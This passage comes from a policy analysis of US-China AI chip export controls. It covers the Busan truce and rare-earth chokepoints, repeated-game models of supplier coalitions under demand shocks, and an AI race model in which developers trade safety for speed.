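Huang estimates the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. In a boom, a complete ban costs Nvidia almost nothing because it can sell the chips elsewhere. Suppose a slump halves Chinese demand to $25 billion and leaves capacity idle. At a gross margin of 75 per cent, the ban would then cost Nvidia nearly $19 billion a year in lost gross profit, even though it would be giving up fewer sales. A slump would lower the cost of the ban only if Nvidia already had spare capacity, in which case the ban would have cost $37.5 billion a year before demand fell, or if Chinese customers almost stopped buying.

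In practice they have nearly stopped buying Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the quarter to October 2026, according to Eastland. That is about 2.5 per cent of its total revenue in the previous quarter. Nvidia has also begun to soften its opposition to controls. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that it signalled openness to limits on exports to American adversaries and will make some foreign cloud companies use its location-tracking software. It did so under threat of legislation, but it also had less to lose because it had few Chinese sales left. ASML has more to lose, because it expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China.

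For AI developers, restraint mostly means taking time over safety. During a boom, investors put money into the companies that seem likely to lead, which rewards companies for releasing a model before their competitors. If that money became scarce, a company might lose less by delaying a release a few months for testing. The best-known formal treatment of this pressure is a model of an AI race.

### A model of the race

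Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman presented the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and only the first one matters. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. When *μ* is large, capability matters more to the result than skipping precautions.

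A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by *d*. If the leader wins with safety *s*, the runner-up can expect a payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity. The runner-up is therefore willing to cut its own safety as far as (1 − *e*)*s* to win, but no further. To stay ahead, the leader needs a lead at least as large as the gap between the two safety levels, which is *es*. The highest safety level it can choose and still stay ahead is thus *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d* is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (*e* = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the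 chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.5, that chance falls to 40 per cent.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*), up to a maximum of 1, where *c* is the team's capability, *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the level of enmity between them. Two fully hostile teams set safety at half their capability, and five set it at a fifth. Halving enmity raises those fractions to two-thirds and one-third. Additional teams and enmity do the most damage when *μ* is small, because teams then have more to gain from taking risks.

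Less intuitively, teams in the model are safest when they know nobody's capability, not even their own. With two fully hostile teams and *μ* = 1, each then chooses a safety level of 0.5, while the winner's safety averages about 0.33 if teams know their own capabilities or everyone's. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a leader that can see a rival close behind has to cut it too.

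### What a slump would do to the race

A slump could make the race safer in two ways. Some developers would fail or merge, leaving fewer teams. Enmity, meaning how much a team loses when a rival wins compared with what it would lose in a disaster, might also fall. If being first brought in less money but a disaster would be as bad as before, losing to a rival would matter less by comparison.

This applies better to companies than to governments. A government that thinks as Mast does has an enmity towards China close to 1 for military reasons, and lower AI revenues wouldn't change that. So the same fear that would keep chip controls in place during a slump would also keep the race between the two countries dangerous. In the model, chip controls may widen the American lead, which would let the US be more careful, but they may also make China more hostile.

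Lack of money could also make companies less careful. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, and no team can go bankrupt. Real developers pay for safety researchers and for the compute used in testing, and a company with six months' cash left might cut both and release an AI model early to bring in revenue. A slump could therefore leave fewer teams, each taking more risks.

Governments might not let the number of teams fall in a slump. Washington has already supported a struggling chip company, taking a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel in August 2025. If states rescued their leading AI developers, the race would continue with public money, and officials would probably care more than investors do about which country won. Subsidies to chipmakers, however, would make them less dependent on Chinese customers and ease the pressure to loosen export controls. Government support could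 therefore protect the supplier coalition while making safety cooperation with China harder.

The model also leaves out agreements. Each team chooses its safety level alone and cannot promise to be careful if the others are. Joint testing and common standards are attempts to make such promises possible. They would also show governments how advanced each other's AI systems are. Unless the promises hold, that knowledge would make the race more dangerous, as it does in the model.

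## The view that bargaining between governments decides

Lobbying by chipmakers and fear of China are domestic pressures on American policy. A third view is that Washington changes its export controls mainly when a foreign government offers something in return or threatens to retaliate if they stay. If so, an economic slump would matter less than whether Beijing could offer a concession that Washington wanted.

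### Trading one concession for another

Issue linkage means making a concession in one field depend on a concession in another. Suppose the United States values one of its chip rules at 5 and would gain 8 if China lifted its limits on rare earths, the metals used in strong magnets. China values those limits at 4 and would gain 7 if the United States dropped the chip rule. Neither government would make its concession for nothing, but if both make them, each has a net gain of 3.

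A deal of this kind partly enforces itself, because a government that brings back its chip rule loses its supply of rare earths. But linking chips to minerals can also spread disputes. If Washington raises tariffs in a dispute over car exports and Beijing responds by withholding minerals, the dispute harms chip factories even though it had nothing to do with chips.

A government's bargaining power in such a deal depends on what it can withhold. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized interdependence*, argue that global networks run through a few central points, whereas many scholars had expected globalisation to scatter economic power. They argue that states with authority over those points can gather information on what passes through and can shut adversaries out (the "chokepoint effect"). They tested the idea on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international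 payments, and found that both fitted. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network for a bargaining advantage.

Edward Fishman argues in Foreign Affairs that a country needs a near monopoly, not just the leading share of a market, to control a chokepoint. Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, and China refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. By this standard, China has a chokepoint in gallium but not in antimony. Fishman counts American tariffs among the weaker tools.

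The 2019 article dealt mostly with American power. By 2025 other states had found chokepoints of their own, and Farrell and Newman wrote in Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* that the United States was now having its own methods used against it. Their main evidence is the "framework deal" of June 2025. They report that American officials acknowledged making concessions on semiconductor controls because China's limits on rare earths were crippling American carmakers and they wanted China to ease them. As part of the exchange, American chip-design software returned to China that July.

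The main objection to this theory is that chokepoints lose their power as buyers find alternatives. The Economist's *Xi Jinping's weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* points out that BMW and Renault already sell electric cars whose motors contain no rare earths, and predicts that China's leverage will weaken the more China uses it. The same should be true of American chip controls, given Huawei's growing output. But carmakers can't redesign a motor in the few weeks that a trade negotiation may last, so a government can use a chokepoint to win a concession long before buyers find a way around it.

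### From the minerals ban to the truce

China's minerals ban of December 2024 has two clauses. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the first forbids exports of dual-use goods to American military users or for military purposes. The second, the only one China has ever suspended, generally prohibits sending gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and tightens reviews of who will use Chinese graphite and for what.

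In April 2025, after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China put export controls on seven rare earths. The June deal briefly eased the shortage. On 30 September BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklist to subsidiaries, and on 9 October China announced much broader controls on rare earths that would apply worldwide.

Trump and Xi agreed the truce in Busan at the end of that month. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China promised to suspend the October controls, issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, and drop its investigations of American semiconductor companies. It also promised to stop shipping certain chemicals used to make fentanyl, and to buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028.

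In return, the United States cut its fentanyl-related tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and kept its higher "reciprocal" tariffs on hold for another year. It also suspended port measures aimed at Chinese shipping and the Affiliates Rule. The law firm Wiley Rein wrote in *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal* that BIS suspended the rule in exchange for China delaying its 9 October controls.

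The Affiliates Rule and the October controls were both less than six weeks old when the suspensions began, so the bargain mostly returned the two governments to where they had been in September. The American list contains only one export control. It doesn't include the October 2022 controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools, or sales of the H200.

In *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told Voice of America that China had suspended restrictions specific to the United States but kept its general licensing requirements and its ban on military users. The White House therefore overstated the change when it described the general licences as the "de facto removal" of the controls China had imposed since 2023. Like Washington, Beijing kept the means to reverse its concession quickly.

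### A year of renewals

Trump and Xi reaffirmed the truce in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to set up a Board of Trade, a standing body to manage trade between the two countries.

Within weeks the Pentagon labelled leading Chinese technology companies as linked to the military. On 22 June China responded by banning exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, including the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, and barring 46 companies from government purchasing. Seth (2026), in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?*, reports that the export ban also covers anyone outside China who passes Chinese dual-use goods to the ten companies, much as the foreign direct product rule applies to foreign factories. The truce didn't prevent retaliation, but China limited it to named companies and left the broad suspensions in place.

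The truce was due to expire on 10 November. On 23 September, after meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent announced an extension to 10 January 2027. According to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026), a report by the website ChinaTechNews, he said they had met to explore "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". He also said China was buying the promised soybeans but falling short on other farm goods. The two sides agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, and China agreed to import American coal in 2027 and 2028, as reported in The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026).

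Turning the extension into law took longer. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that BIS still hadn't acted on it by late October. The new suspension appeared in the Federal Register on 9 November, the day the old one ended. According to Crowell & Moring, BIS gave no substantive reason for extending it. American law therefore doesn't make the suspension depend on Chinese minerals. The link is political, and either government can deny that it has broken any commitment.

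The hardest test came later that month with the American limits on renting out chips, which China's Commerce Ministry said violated the understandings between the two presidents. China's suspension of its minerals ban was due to expire on 27 November, and The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) points out that Beijing could have retaliated by letting it lapse, without announcing any new restriction. Instead, on 24 November, Beijing extended the suspension to 27 January. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets, which went towards a pledge from the May summit.

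### The tariff proposals of 25 November

The next day the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) proposed new tariffs on 14 economies, including China and most of the supplier coalition. It acted under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States respond to foreign practices that it finds unreasonable. The practice here is "structural excess capacity", in which government support leads factories to persistently produce more than they would under market conditions.

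The US government mostly presents these tariffs as replacing the emergency tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February, and many of the rates match those that governments had already accepted in deals. The table gives the rates for China, the supplier coalition and two Southeast Asian economies that host data centres, from The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) and Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026). Business Standard reported the lower rate for Singapore.

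| Economy | Proposed rate | Rate after talks |
|---|---|---|
| China | Up to 20% | Up to 40% if they fail |
| Japan, European Union (including the Netherlands) | 15% | 20% if they fail |
| South Korea, Taiwan | 15% | 25% if they fail |
| Malaysia | Up to 18% | 25% if they fail |
| Singapore | Up to 20% | 10% if they succeed |

For China, the 20 per cent includes the 12.5 per cent tariff that Washington already charges on many Chinese goods over forced labour, so the increase on those goods would be 7.5 percentage points. Older tariffs over intellectual property would be added to the 20 per cent. Some goods would face 10 per cent, and others would be exempt. According to Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026), the exemptions follow American commitments under the Board of Trade. This suggests that the board has begun to affect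 policy.

The trigger for the 40 per cent tariff is less clear. Wiley Rein reads the draft as allowing USTR to impose it on all Chinese goods if talks failed to deal with excess capacity, so China could keep every promise about minerals and still face the tariff. Ventura (2026), in *Trump Administration Unveils New Tariffs for China, the European Union, and More*, reports that the tariff could follow if Beijing failed to honour the truce. In that case, a breach over minerals could bring tariffs on furniture, which would be a clear case of issue linkage.

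None of this has taken effect. USTR is accepting written comments until 5 January and will open hearings on 25 January. The truce will lapse or be renewed between those dates. China's suspension of its minerals ban runs until 27 January, so Beijing will see whether Washington has renewed the truce before it has to decide whether to resume its ban on gallium, whether or not it planned the timing.

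China responded mildly at first. Its foreign ministry called the proposal "political maneuvering" but said both countries should maintain the truce, and its Commerce Ministry reserved the right to take "necessary measures". Japan called the 15 per cent rate "regrettable", and Singapore denied that it subsidises manufacturing for export. Allies and rivals thus face the same kind of tariff at different rates. Gundermann (2026) argues in *USTR's Overcapacity Findings* that the tariffs will hurt American efforts to deal with global excess capacity. They could also hurt cooperation on chips, because Washington wants help from several of the governments it is threatening, and some of them, including the Dutch, already resist parts of its chip policy.

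### How well bargaining explains China's restraint

Linkage probably helped to restrain China in November 2026. Beijing had a grievance and a ready means of retaliating, but retaliating would have put tariff relief and the pause on the Affiliates Rule at risk. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told The Straits Times that China was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce while retaining "a re-escalation switch if Washington's next chip move goes further". Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said China's response would depend on how much the American measures hurt Chinese companies.

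There are other explanations for China's restraint, however. The chip rule was new, and its effect would depend on how strictly Washington enforced it, so China lost little by waiting. Xi also wants calm before the 2027 Communist Party congress, where he is expected to secure a fourth term. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought Beijing had probably planned the extension before Trump helped restore Huang at Nvidia, although the early announcement may have been a message to Trump. We can't tell from a single decision how much of the restraint was due to linkage.

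China renewed the truce even after the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Washington had imposed under emergency powers. Relief from those tariffs was a large part of what Washington gave in Busan, and after the ruling China no longer had to make concessions to get it. China may have expected the tariffs to return on another legal basis, as they are now doing, or it may have valued the suspension of the Affiliates Rule and stable relations enough to continue. Either way, the two governments seem to care about more than the concessions listed in the truce.

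China also kept preparing new ways to apply pressure. On 30 November it announced that from 29 December exporters would need licences for certain legged robots, their joints and related software. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gives national security as the official reason, since such robots can be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) called the move tit-for-tat, following American restrictions in July on foreign-made robots. The announcement came two weeks before Trump was due to host Xi in Miami, according to The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026).

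Chinese companies shipped 97 per cent of the world's humanoid robots in the first three quarters of 2026, which easily meets Fishman's test of near monopoly. But most of the buyers are researchers and other robot makers, and factories don't yet use them on a large scale. An export ban would hurt far less than a shortage of rare-earth magnets, which can stop a car plant. For now, the controls are probably more useful as something to trade away in later negotiations.

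Bargaining explains the timing of several American concessions better than market conditions do. Washington dropped its licence requirement for design software and suspended the Affiliates Rule during a boom, each time soon after China had restricted rare earths. Markets still matter, because they affect how much damage a threat would do. If a slump left chip factories half idle, they would need less gallium, and China's ban would hurt them less. But a president already facing a falling stock market might be more willing to make concessions to avoid a dispute with Beijing. The first effect would weaken China's leverage and the second would strengthen it. Neither has been observed yet, because the truce has existed only in good economic times.

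### What linkage does to a security rule

For more than a year, the United States has left open the loophole that the Affiliates Rule was meant to close, in return for minerals and farm sales. This is a security risk if the loophole is dangerous, and if it isn't very dangerous, foreign companies have some reason to treat the rule as a bargaining chip. Defenders of the deal can reply that rare earths are a security interest too, since American weapons and factories need them, and that giving up a new rule to maintain the supply was sensible.

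That defence is reasonable for one swap but weaker as a general policy. Both governments have now seen that a new control can win a concession, so both have an incentive to write controls they are willing to give up. Such swaps also make it harder to persuade other governments that a control is about security. The United States asks the Netherlands and Japan to forgo sales of chipmaking tools on the grounds that China's access to them is dangerous. An ally that has watched the United States suspend a control partly in return for soybean purchases may reasonably ask what it could get from China by relaxing its own controls.

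The damage has been limited so far. Governments have traded concessions on design software and the reach of the blacklist, but the published deals have not included the ban on Nvidia's best chips or the controls on chipmaking tools. If Congress passed the AI OVERWATCH Act, the controls would be harder to bargain away, but China would have less to gain from keeping the truce.

### Two leaders

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for their third meeting of 2026, with a fourth due in Miami. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump told Xi, "As long as you and I are in charge ..." If the truce depends on this relationship, an election, an illness or a change of mood could end it, whatever happens to AI shares.

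Chinese officials seem to rely on Trump personally. Zhou partly explained Beijing's patience by saying that American agencies have "different practices", which implies that the president might overrule the strict ones. But the Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the chip rule, and Bessent's Treasury is also negotiating the truce. Either Trump accepted the rule or his closest officials went ahead without much fear of his reaction. Neither possibility suggests that Trump's friendship with Xi protects China from new controls.

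Other people could continue some of the bargaining. Bessent and He Lifeng negotiated the September extension, and officials held the Board of Trade's first meeting by video on 13 November, six days before the Shenzhen summit. But the board is new, and its first working group will deal with agriculture. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls.

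The exchange of controls also began before the leaders' friendship. China imposed its minerals ban while Biden was president, in response to his chip controls, and its share of rare-earth refining won't change when either leader leaves office. A successor to Trump would face the same chokepoints and probably some of the same bargains. The personal relationship seems to matter most for how long each side waits before it answers a provocation. In November that willingness to wait kept gallium moving to American factories, and the current suspension extends it by only two months.

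## How a shock changes the incentive to break ranks

Lobbying by chipmakers, fear of China and bargaining between governments all affect what a government gains or loses by breaking an arrangement. Economists study such choices with repeated games, in which the same players face the same decision many times and can punish each other for earlier choices. Even in a very simple repeated game, how long a shock lasts can matter as much as how big it is.

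### A game between two suppliers

Suppose two governments each have a company that makes similar chipmaking tools, and each decides every year whether to let its company sell them to China. (AI chips fit this setting less well because their leading suppliers are both American.) While both governments block sales, each gets a benefit *b* per year, mainly from facing a weaker rival. If one allows sales, it gets *m* that year because its company has the market to itself. The other government responds by allowing sales from the next year on, and each then gets *p* per year.

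Let *b* be 4, *m* be 6 and *p* be 2. All the numbers in this game are illustrative, and nobody knows the real values.

Whether the arrangement lasts depends on how much each government cares about later years. The discount factor, *δ*, is the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives to next year's benefits compared with this year's. At a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit of 10 next year is worth 9 today. A government that always withholds gets benefits worth *b*/(1 − *δ*) in total, while one that breaks ranks gets *m* + *δp*/(1 − *δ*). Withholding therefore lasts if

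*δ* ≥ (*m* − *b*)/(*m* − *p*).

With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.5. A government that breaks ranks gains an extra 2 this year and loses 2 in every later year, so it has no reason to break ranks if it gives next year at least half the weight it gives this year.

The threat to start selling in response has to be believable. This holds if withholding alone is worth less than 2, which seems plausible for similar tools, since the Chinese factory would get them anyway. Sales also have to be discovered quickly. If a seller can hide them for two years, the threshold rises to the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71.

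### Why the length of a shock matters

A shock multiplies the value of sales to China, both *m* and *p*, by a factor *k*. If a slump elsewhere leaves factories idle, companies need each sale to China more, and *k* might rise to 1.5. If demand in China halves, *k* falls to 0.5.

When the shock is lasting, the threshold becomes 1.5 − 1/*k*, which is 0.83 at *k* = 1.5. At that value, a lone seller gets 9, so the immediate gain from breaking ranks rises from 2 to 5. The later loss falls from 2 a year to 1 because a shared market is now worth 3. At *k* = 2, a shared market is worth as much as withholding, so the governments would sell however patient they were.

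If the same shock lasts only a year, the threshold is (6*k* − 4)/(6*k* − 2), or 0.71 at *k* = 1.5. The immediate gain is again 5, but the government expects an ordinary market afterwards, in which it would lose 2 a year if the arrangement ended.

| Case | Gain from breaking ranks this year | Cost in each later year | Lowest discount factor that sustains withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
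| Sales worth 1.5 times as much for one year | 5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Sales worth 1.5 times as much from now on | 5 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Chinese demand halves from now on | None | 3 | No threshold |
| Benefit of withholding falls to 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |

When Chinese demand halves, a lone seller gets 3, less than the 4 from withholding, so even a very impatient government isn't tempted to sell. But a fall in Chinese demand may coincide with a slump elsewhere. If potential sales in China halve but idle factories make each sale three times as valuable, *k* is 1.5 and the temptation grows.

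How long governments expect a shock to last matters more than how long it actually lasts. A government that mistakes a bad year for a permanent change faces the higher threshold for cooperation, and it may break ranks just before the market recovers.

If a technical disappointment made AI seem less important and the benefit of withholding fell to 3, the threshold would rise to 0.75 with the value of sales unchanged. But the disappointment would probably also reduce Chinese demand for tools. If the value of sales fell by a quarter as well, the threshold would return to 0.5, because it depends only on the ratio of the two values. So a technical disappointment threatens the arrangement mainly if officials lose interest in AI faster than Chinese customers do.

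### When governments doubt that the arrangement will last

An election or an unrelated tariff dispute could end the arrangement even if both suppliers comply. Suppose it survives each year with probability 0.8, which gives it an average life of five years. A government receives the later benefits of withholding only if the arrangement still exists, so a discount factor of 0.9 is effectively 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

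A discount factor of 0.72 is easily high enough in normal times and barely high enough in a one-year shock, but it is too low in a lasting shock or if the benefit of withholding falls to 3. Without the doubt, the discount factor would be 0.9, which is high enough for every case in the table. The difference between 0.72 and 0.71 is far too small to support conclusions about real governments, but the game shows how an arrangement can work well for years and still have little protection against a slump. Doubt can also reinforce itself, because a government that expects its partner to leave has more reason to leave first. An arrangement that governments renew for two months at a time, as they did with the truce, probably creates more doubt than one with no end date.

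### Price wars in booms

The game resembles a standard account of how companies fix prices without a contract. Each company keeps its price high because it fears that undercutting the others would start a price war. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984, published as an article in 1986), Rotemberg and Saloner argued that booms often threaten this arrangement more than recessions do, contrary to the view of many economists that price wars break out in recessions.

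In the basic model, companies see how strong demand is before they set prices. A company that slightly undercuts its rivals takes the whole market, so with five companies it gains about four times its usual profit. That gain is larger when demand is high. The punishment comes in later periods, when demand will on average be normal, so it doesn't grow with the boom. The companies therefore lower their prices when demand is very strong, which leaves less to gain from undercutting.

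Some of the evidence comes from a cartel of railways between Chicago and New York in the 1880s. Its members broke their agreement most often in 1881, 1884 and 1885, when they carried between 5.1 and 7.7 million bushels of grain a year, compared with at most 4.1 million in the other four years. Low prices could have caused the high traffic, so Rotemberg and Saloner also looked at how long ice had closed the competing route across the Great Lakes and how much grain farmers had grown. These measures mostly suggested strong demand in the years of price wars, although the grain harvest of 1881 was the smallest of the seven. The American car industry also had a price war in 1955, when the economy grew by 7 per cent. These cases give good reason to doubt the old belief about recessions, but they cover too few years and industries to establish a general rule.

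By the same reasoning, the supplier coalition is most at risk during a slump outside China. Companies in a cartel are tempted to break ranks when an extra sale is unusually valuable, as it is in a boom. For chipmakers, an extra sale to China is most valuable when their other customers stop buying. A boom confined to China would also tempt them.

In a cartel, a lasting rise in demand raises the profits from cooperating along with the profits from cheating, so *b*, *m* and *p* all grow together and the threshold doesn't move. Rotemberg and Saloner accordingly suggest that companies might keep colluding if they knew that future demand would also be high. But the security benefit of withholding chips doesn't rise with the value of Chinese sales, so a lasting shock is worse for the coalition than a brief one.

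### Mistaking weak demand for cheating

Companies in Rotemberg and Saloner's model know how strong demand is and can see what their rivals charge. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, consider a cartel whose members can't tell whether a drop in the market price means that someone has secretly sold more or that customers want less. If they never responded, cheating would be safe, so they respond to any large enough drop with a period of price competition. Weak demand can therefore start a price war even when nobody has cheated.

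According to Rotemberg and Saloner, Porter tested this idea on the same railways, using weekly data, and did not find that the agreement broke down when demand was unexpectedly low. But the railways may not be a good guide to chip controls. A railway manager could guess from the ice on the lakes how much grain would come by rail. A Dutch official who sees ASML losing Chinese orders has less information to explain the loss. The customer may be short of money, or may have bought a Chinese tool or found a supplier in Japan, and each government publishes only part of what it licenses.

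A slump adds to this confusion because orders fall everywhere at once. In the same year, it could tempt members of the coalition to cheat and make them wrongly suspect each other of cheating, so it would be hard to tell afterwards which had done the damage. Even if the governments later learned that nobody had cheated, they might not be able to restore the old limits, because their companies would already have signed contracts with Chinese customers. The risk of such a mistake is another reason for a government to put the yearly chance of survival below 1.

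### Tariffs that bend instead of breaking

The fear of a trade war helps to keep tariffs low in a similar way. *A Theory of Managed Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1988) models two countries, each of which could gain at first by taxing trade to move prices in its favour. A surge in trade increases that gain without changing what the country would lose in later years. The two governments can still cooperate by raising tariffs during the surge just enough to remove the temptation to break ranks, then returning to low tariffs when it is over.

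Bown and Crowley (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements*, tested this on the special tariffs that the United States imposed on goods from 49 countries between 1997 and 2006. An anti-dumping tariff was 35 per cent more likely when recent import growth was one standard deviation higher. Tariffs were much less likely in industries with volatile imports, which also fits the model because a surge in those industries is less unusual. Lobbying by domestic companies hurt by import surges could also explain the tariffs, but the results held after controlling for employment, inventories and industry concentration.

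The chip game does not allow such a compromise, because a government either withholds everything or sells freely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses a similar simplification to model the stability of AI agreements. In its model, an agreement collapses as soon as anyone detects a violation, although the paper acknowledges that real violations range from refusing one inspection to training a forbidden model in a secret data centre. Governments that control chip exports also have many intermediate options, such as licensing an older product.

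If the two suppliers respond to the one-year shock by jointly opening 40 per cent of the Chinese market for that year, and payoffs change in proportion, the gain from breaking ranks falls from 5 to 3 and the threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.6. The same compromise doesn't help in a lasting shock, because the governments would have to repeat it every year, which would reduce the value of the arrangement by the same proportion as the temptation. Washington's licences for the H200 look a little like a limited opening, but Washington granted them on its own and during a boom.

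Slow growth also weakens the fear of a trade war, as Bagwell and Staiger argued in *Protection and the Business Cycle* (1995). In the chip game, an effective discount factor of 0.72 would act like 0.79 if the yearly advantage of keeping the arrangement grew by 10 per cent a year. If the advantage shrank by 10 per cent a year, the factor would act like 0.65, too low to pass even the one-year test.

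The history of tariffs supports this theory less clearly than economists once thought. Rose (2012), in *Protectionism Isn't Counter-Cyclic (anymore)*, compared 18 measures of trade protection with the business cycle in more than 60 countries over 30 years. Protection tended to rise in recessions before the Second World War but has not done so systematically since, and Rose found no clear increase in 2009. Of 85 estimates based on alternative measures of protection, only eight were statistically significant, and some of those showed protection rising in good times.

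Rose's finding conflicts with Bown and Crowley's evidence on unemployment and import investigations before 2008, though their quarterly product counts can detect smaller reactions than Rose's broader, mostly annual figures can. Both findings could be right if governments protect a few products in a recession but leave most tariffs alone. A similar response on chips would be to grant a few extra export licences while keeping most of the controls.

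### What the game leaves out

In the game, a government that breaks ranks loses only the arrangement. The United States can also punish foreign companies directly, as it did with Bosch. Suppose the prospect of such penalties reduces a lone seller's first-year payoff by 3. In a lasting slump with *k* = 1.5, the gain from breaking ranks falls from 5 to 2 and the threshold falls from 0.83 to 0.67, so a government whose effective discount factor is 0.72 would keep withholding. Coercion could hold the coalition together through a slump that voluntary cooperation wouldn't survive. Over a longer period, it may break the coalition apart if allies drop American technology, as foreign satellite makers reportedly did.

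The game also treats each government as one person with steady preferences. A president with a year left in office may care much less about the distant future than the officials who run the controls do, and lobbying can change how much a government values sales even if the market hasn't changed. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies agreements in which each government learns privately, after signing, how much political pressure it faces. The coalition has this problem too. If the Dutch government asked for an exception during a slump because ASML's workers were angry, the US and Japanese governments couldn't easily tell how serious the pressure was, and every member would have a reason to exaggerate the pressure it faced.

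Finally, the suppliers have different interests. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, includes a simulation in which language models played 13 governments, companies and other groups affected by the American chip controls of 2022. In the simulation, toolmakers and TSMC favoured adjusting the controls, political actors favoured expanding them, and Taiwan favoured keeping them because its security depends on its factories remaining indispensable. This is weak evidence, since the models may just have repeated published commentary on the controls, but it's plausible that the suppliers' interests differ in roughly this way.

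Such differences matter because an arrangement that needs every member is only as stable as its least committed one. Suppose one government gets 4 a year from withholding, the other gets 2.5, and both have an effective discount factor of 0.72. The second government would start selling even without a shock, because its threshold is 0.88. Using their average payoff of 3.25 would miss this, because it gives a threshold of only 0.69.

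## What governments did when AI shares fell

In the game between suppliers, a slump tempts governments to sell to China if it idles factories and seems likely to last. Share prices can fall for months before any factory slows down, so a market fall is an imperfect proxy for a slump. Still, AI shares have fallen sharply several times since the start of 2025, and each fall gave the US government a reason to loosen its controls, but on two of those occasions it tightened them.

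### From DeepSeek to the summer of 2026

On 27 January 2025 Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that performed almost as well as the best American ones and had apparently cost far less to develop, so investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. This could have led to looser or tighter export controls. Weaker demand would make Chinese customers more valuable to Nvidia, but a strong Chinese model was a reason to worry about the chips China was already getting.

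Over the next six months the US government both tightened and loosened its export controls. It began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May and agreed to grant H20 licences in July. Nvidia's shares had more than recovered by the time of this concession on China, and that month Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

The US imposed the H20 control during a second market fall. Share prices collapsed after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world on 2 April 2025. On 9 April he paused most of the new tariffs for 90 days, but not those on China. The same day, his officials told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20. Trump retreated on tariffs under pressure from the markets while his government tightened a chip control that would cost Nvidia billions of dollars. But shareholders could not object to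 the control beforehand, because Nvidia did not disclose it until 15 April.

The sell-off of June 2026 was smaller. Ruwitch (2026), in *Is AI 'one big bubble?'*, attributes it to doubts about whether AI spending would pay off, after companies around the world invested more than $580 billion in a year. On 23 June Micron fell more than 13 per cent, having risen nearly 800 per cent over the previous year, and the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, fell more than 2 per cent. Samsung and SK Hynix lost 12 per cent each. The day before, China had banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies, but the investors and analysts Ruwitch quotes talk about returns on AI.

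Washington did loosen one control soon after the June fall. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls* lists an easing of the rules for the United Arab Emirates on 10 July, 17 days after Micron's shares fell. That is very little time to plan and write an export rule, and the Emirates, unlike China, are a customer Washington wants to keep. Washington made no major change to its limits on China until November. By then the June fall was long over, as the Nasdaq had set a record in October and Nvidia had reached a value of about $5.7 trillion.

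### November 2026

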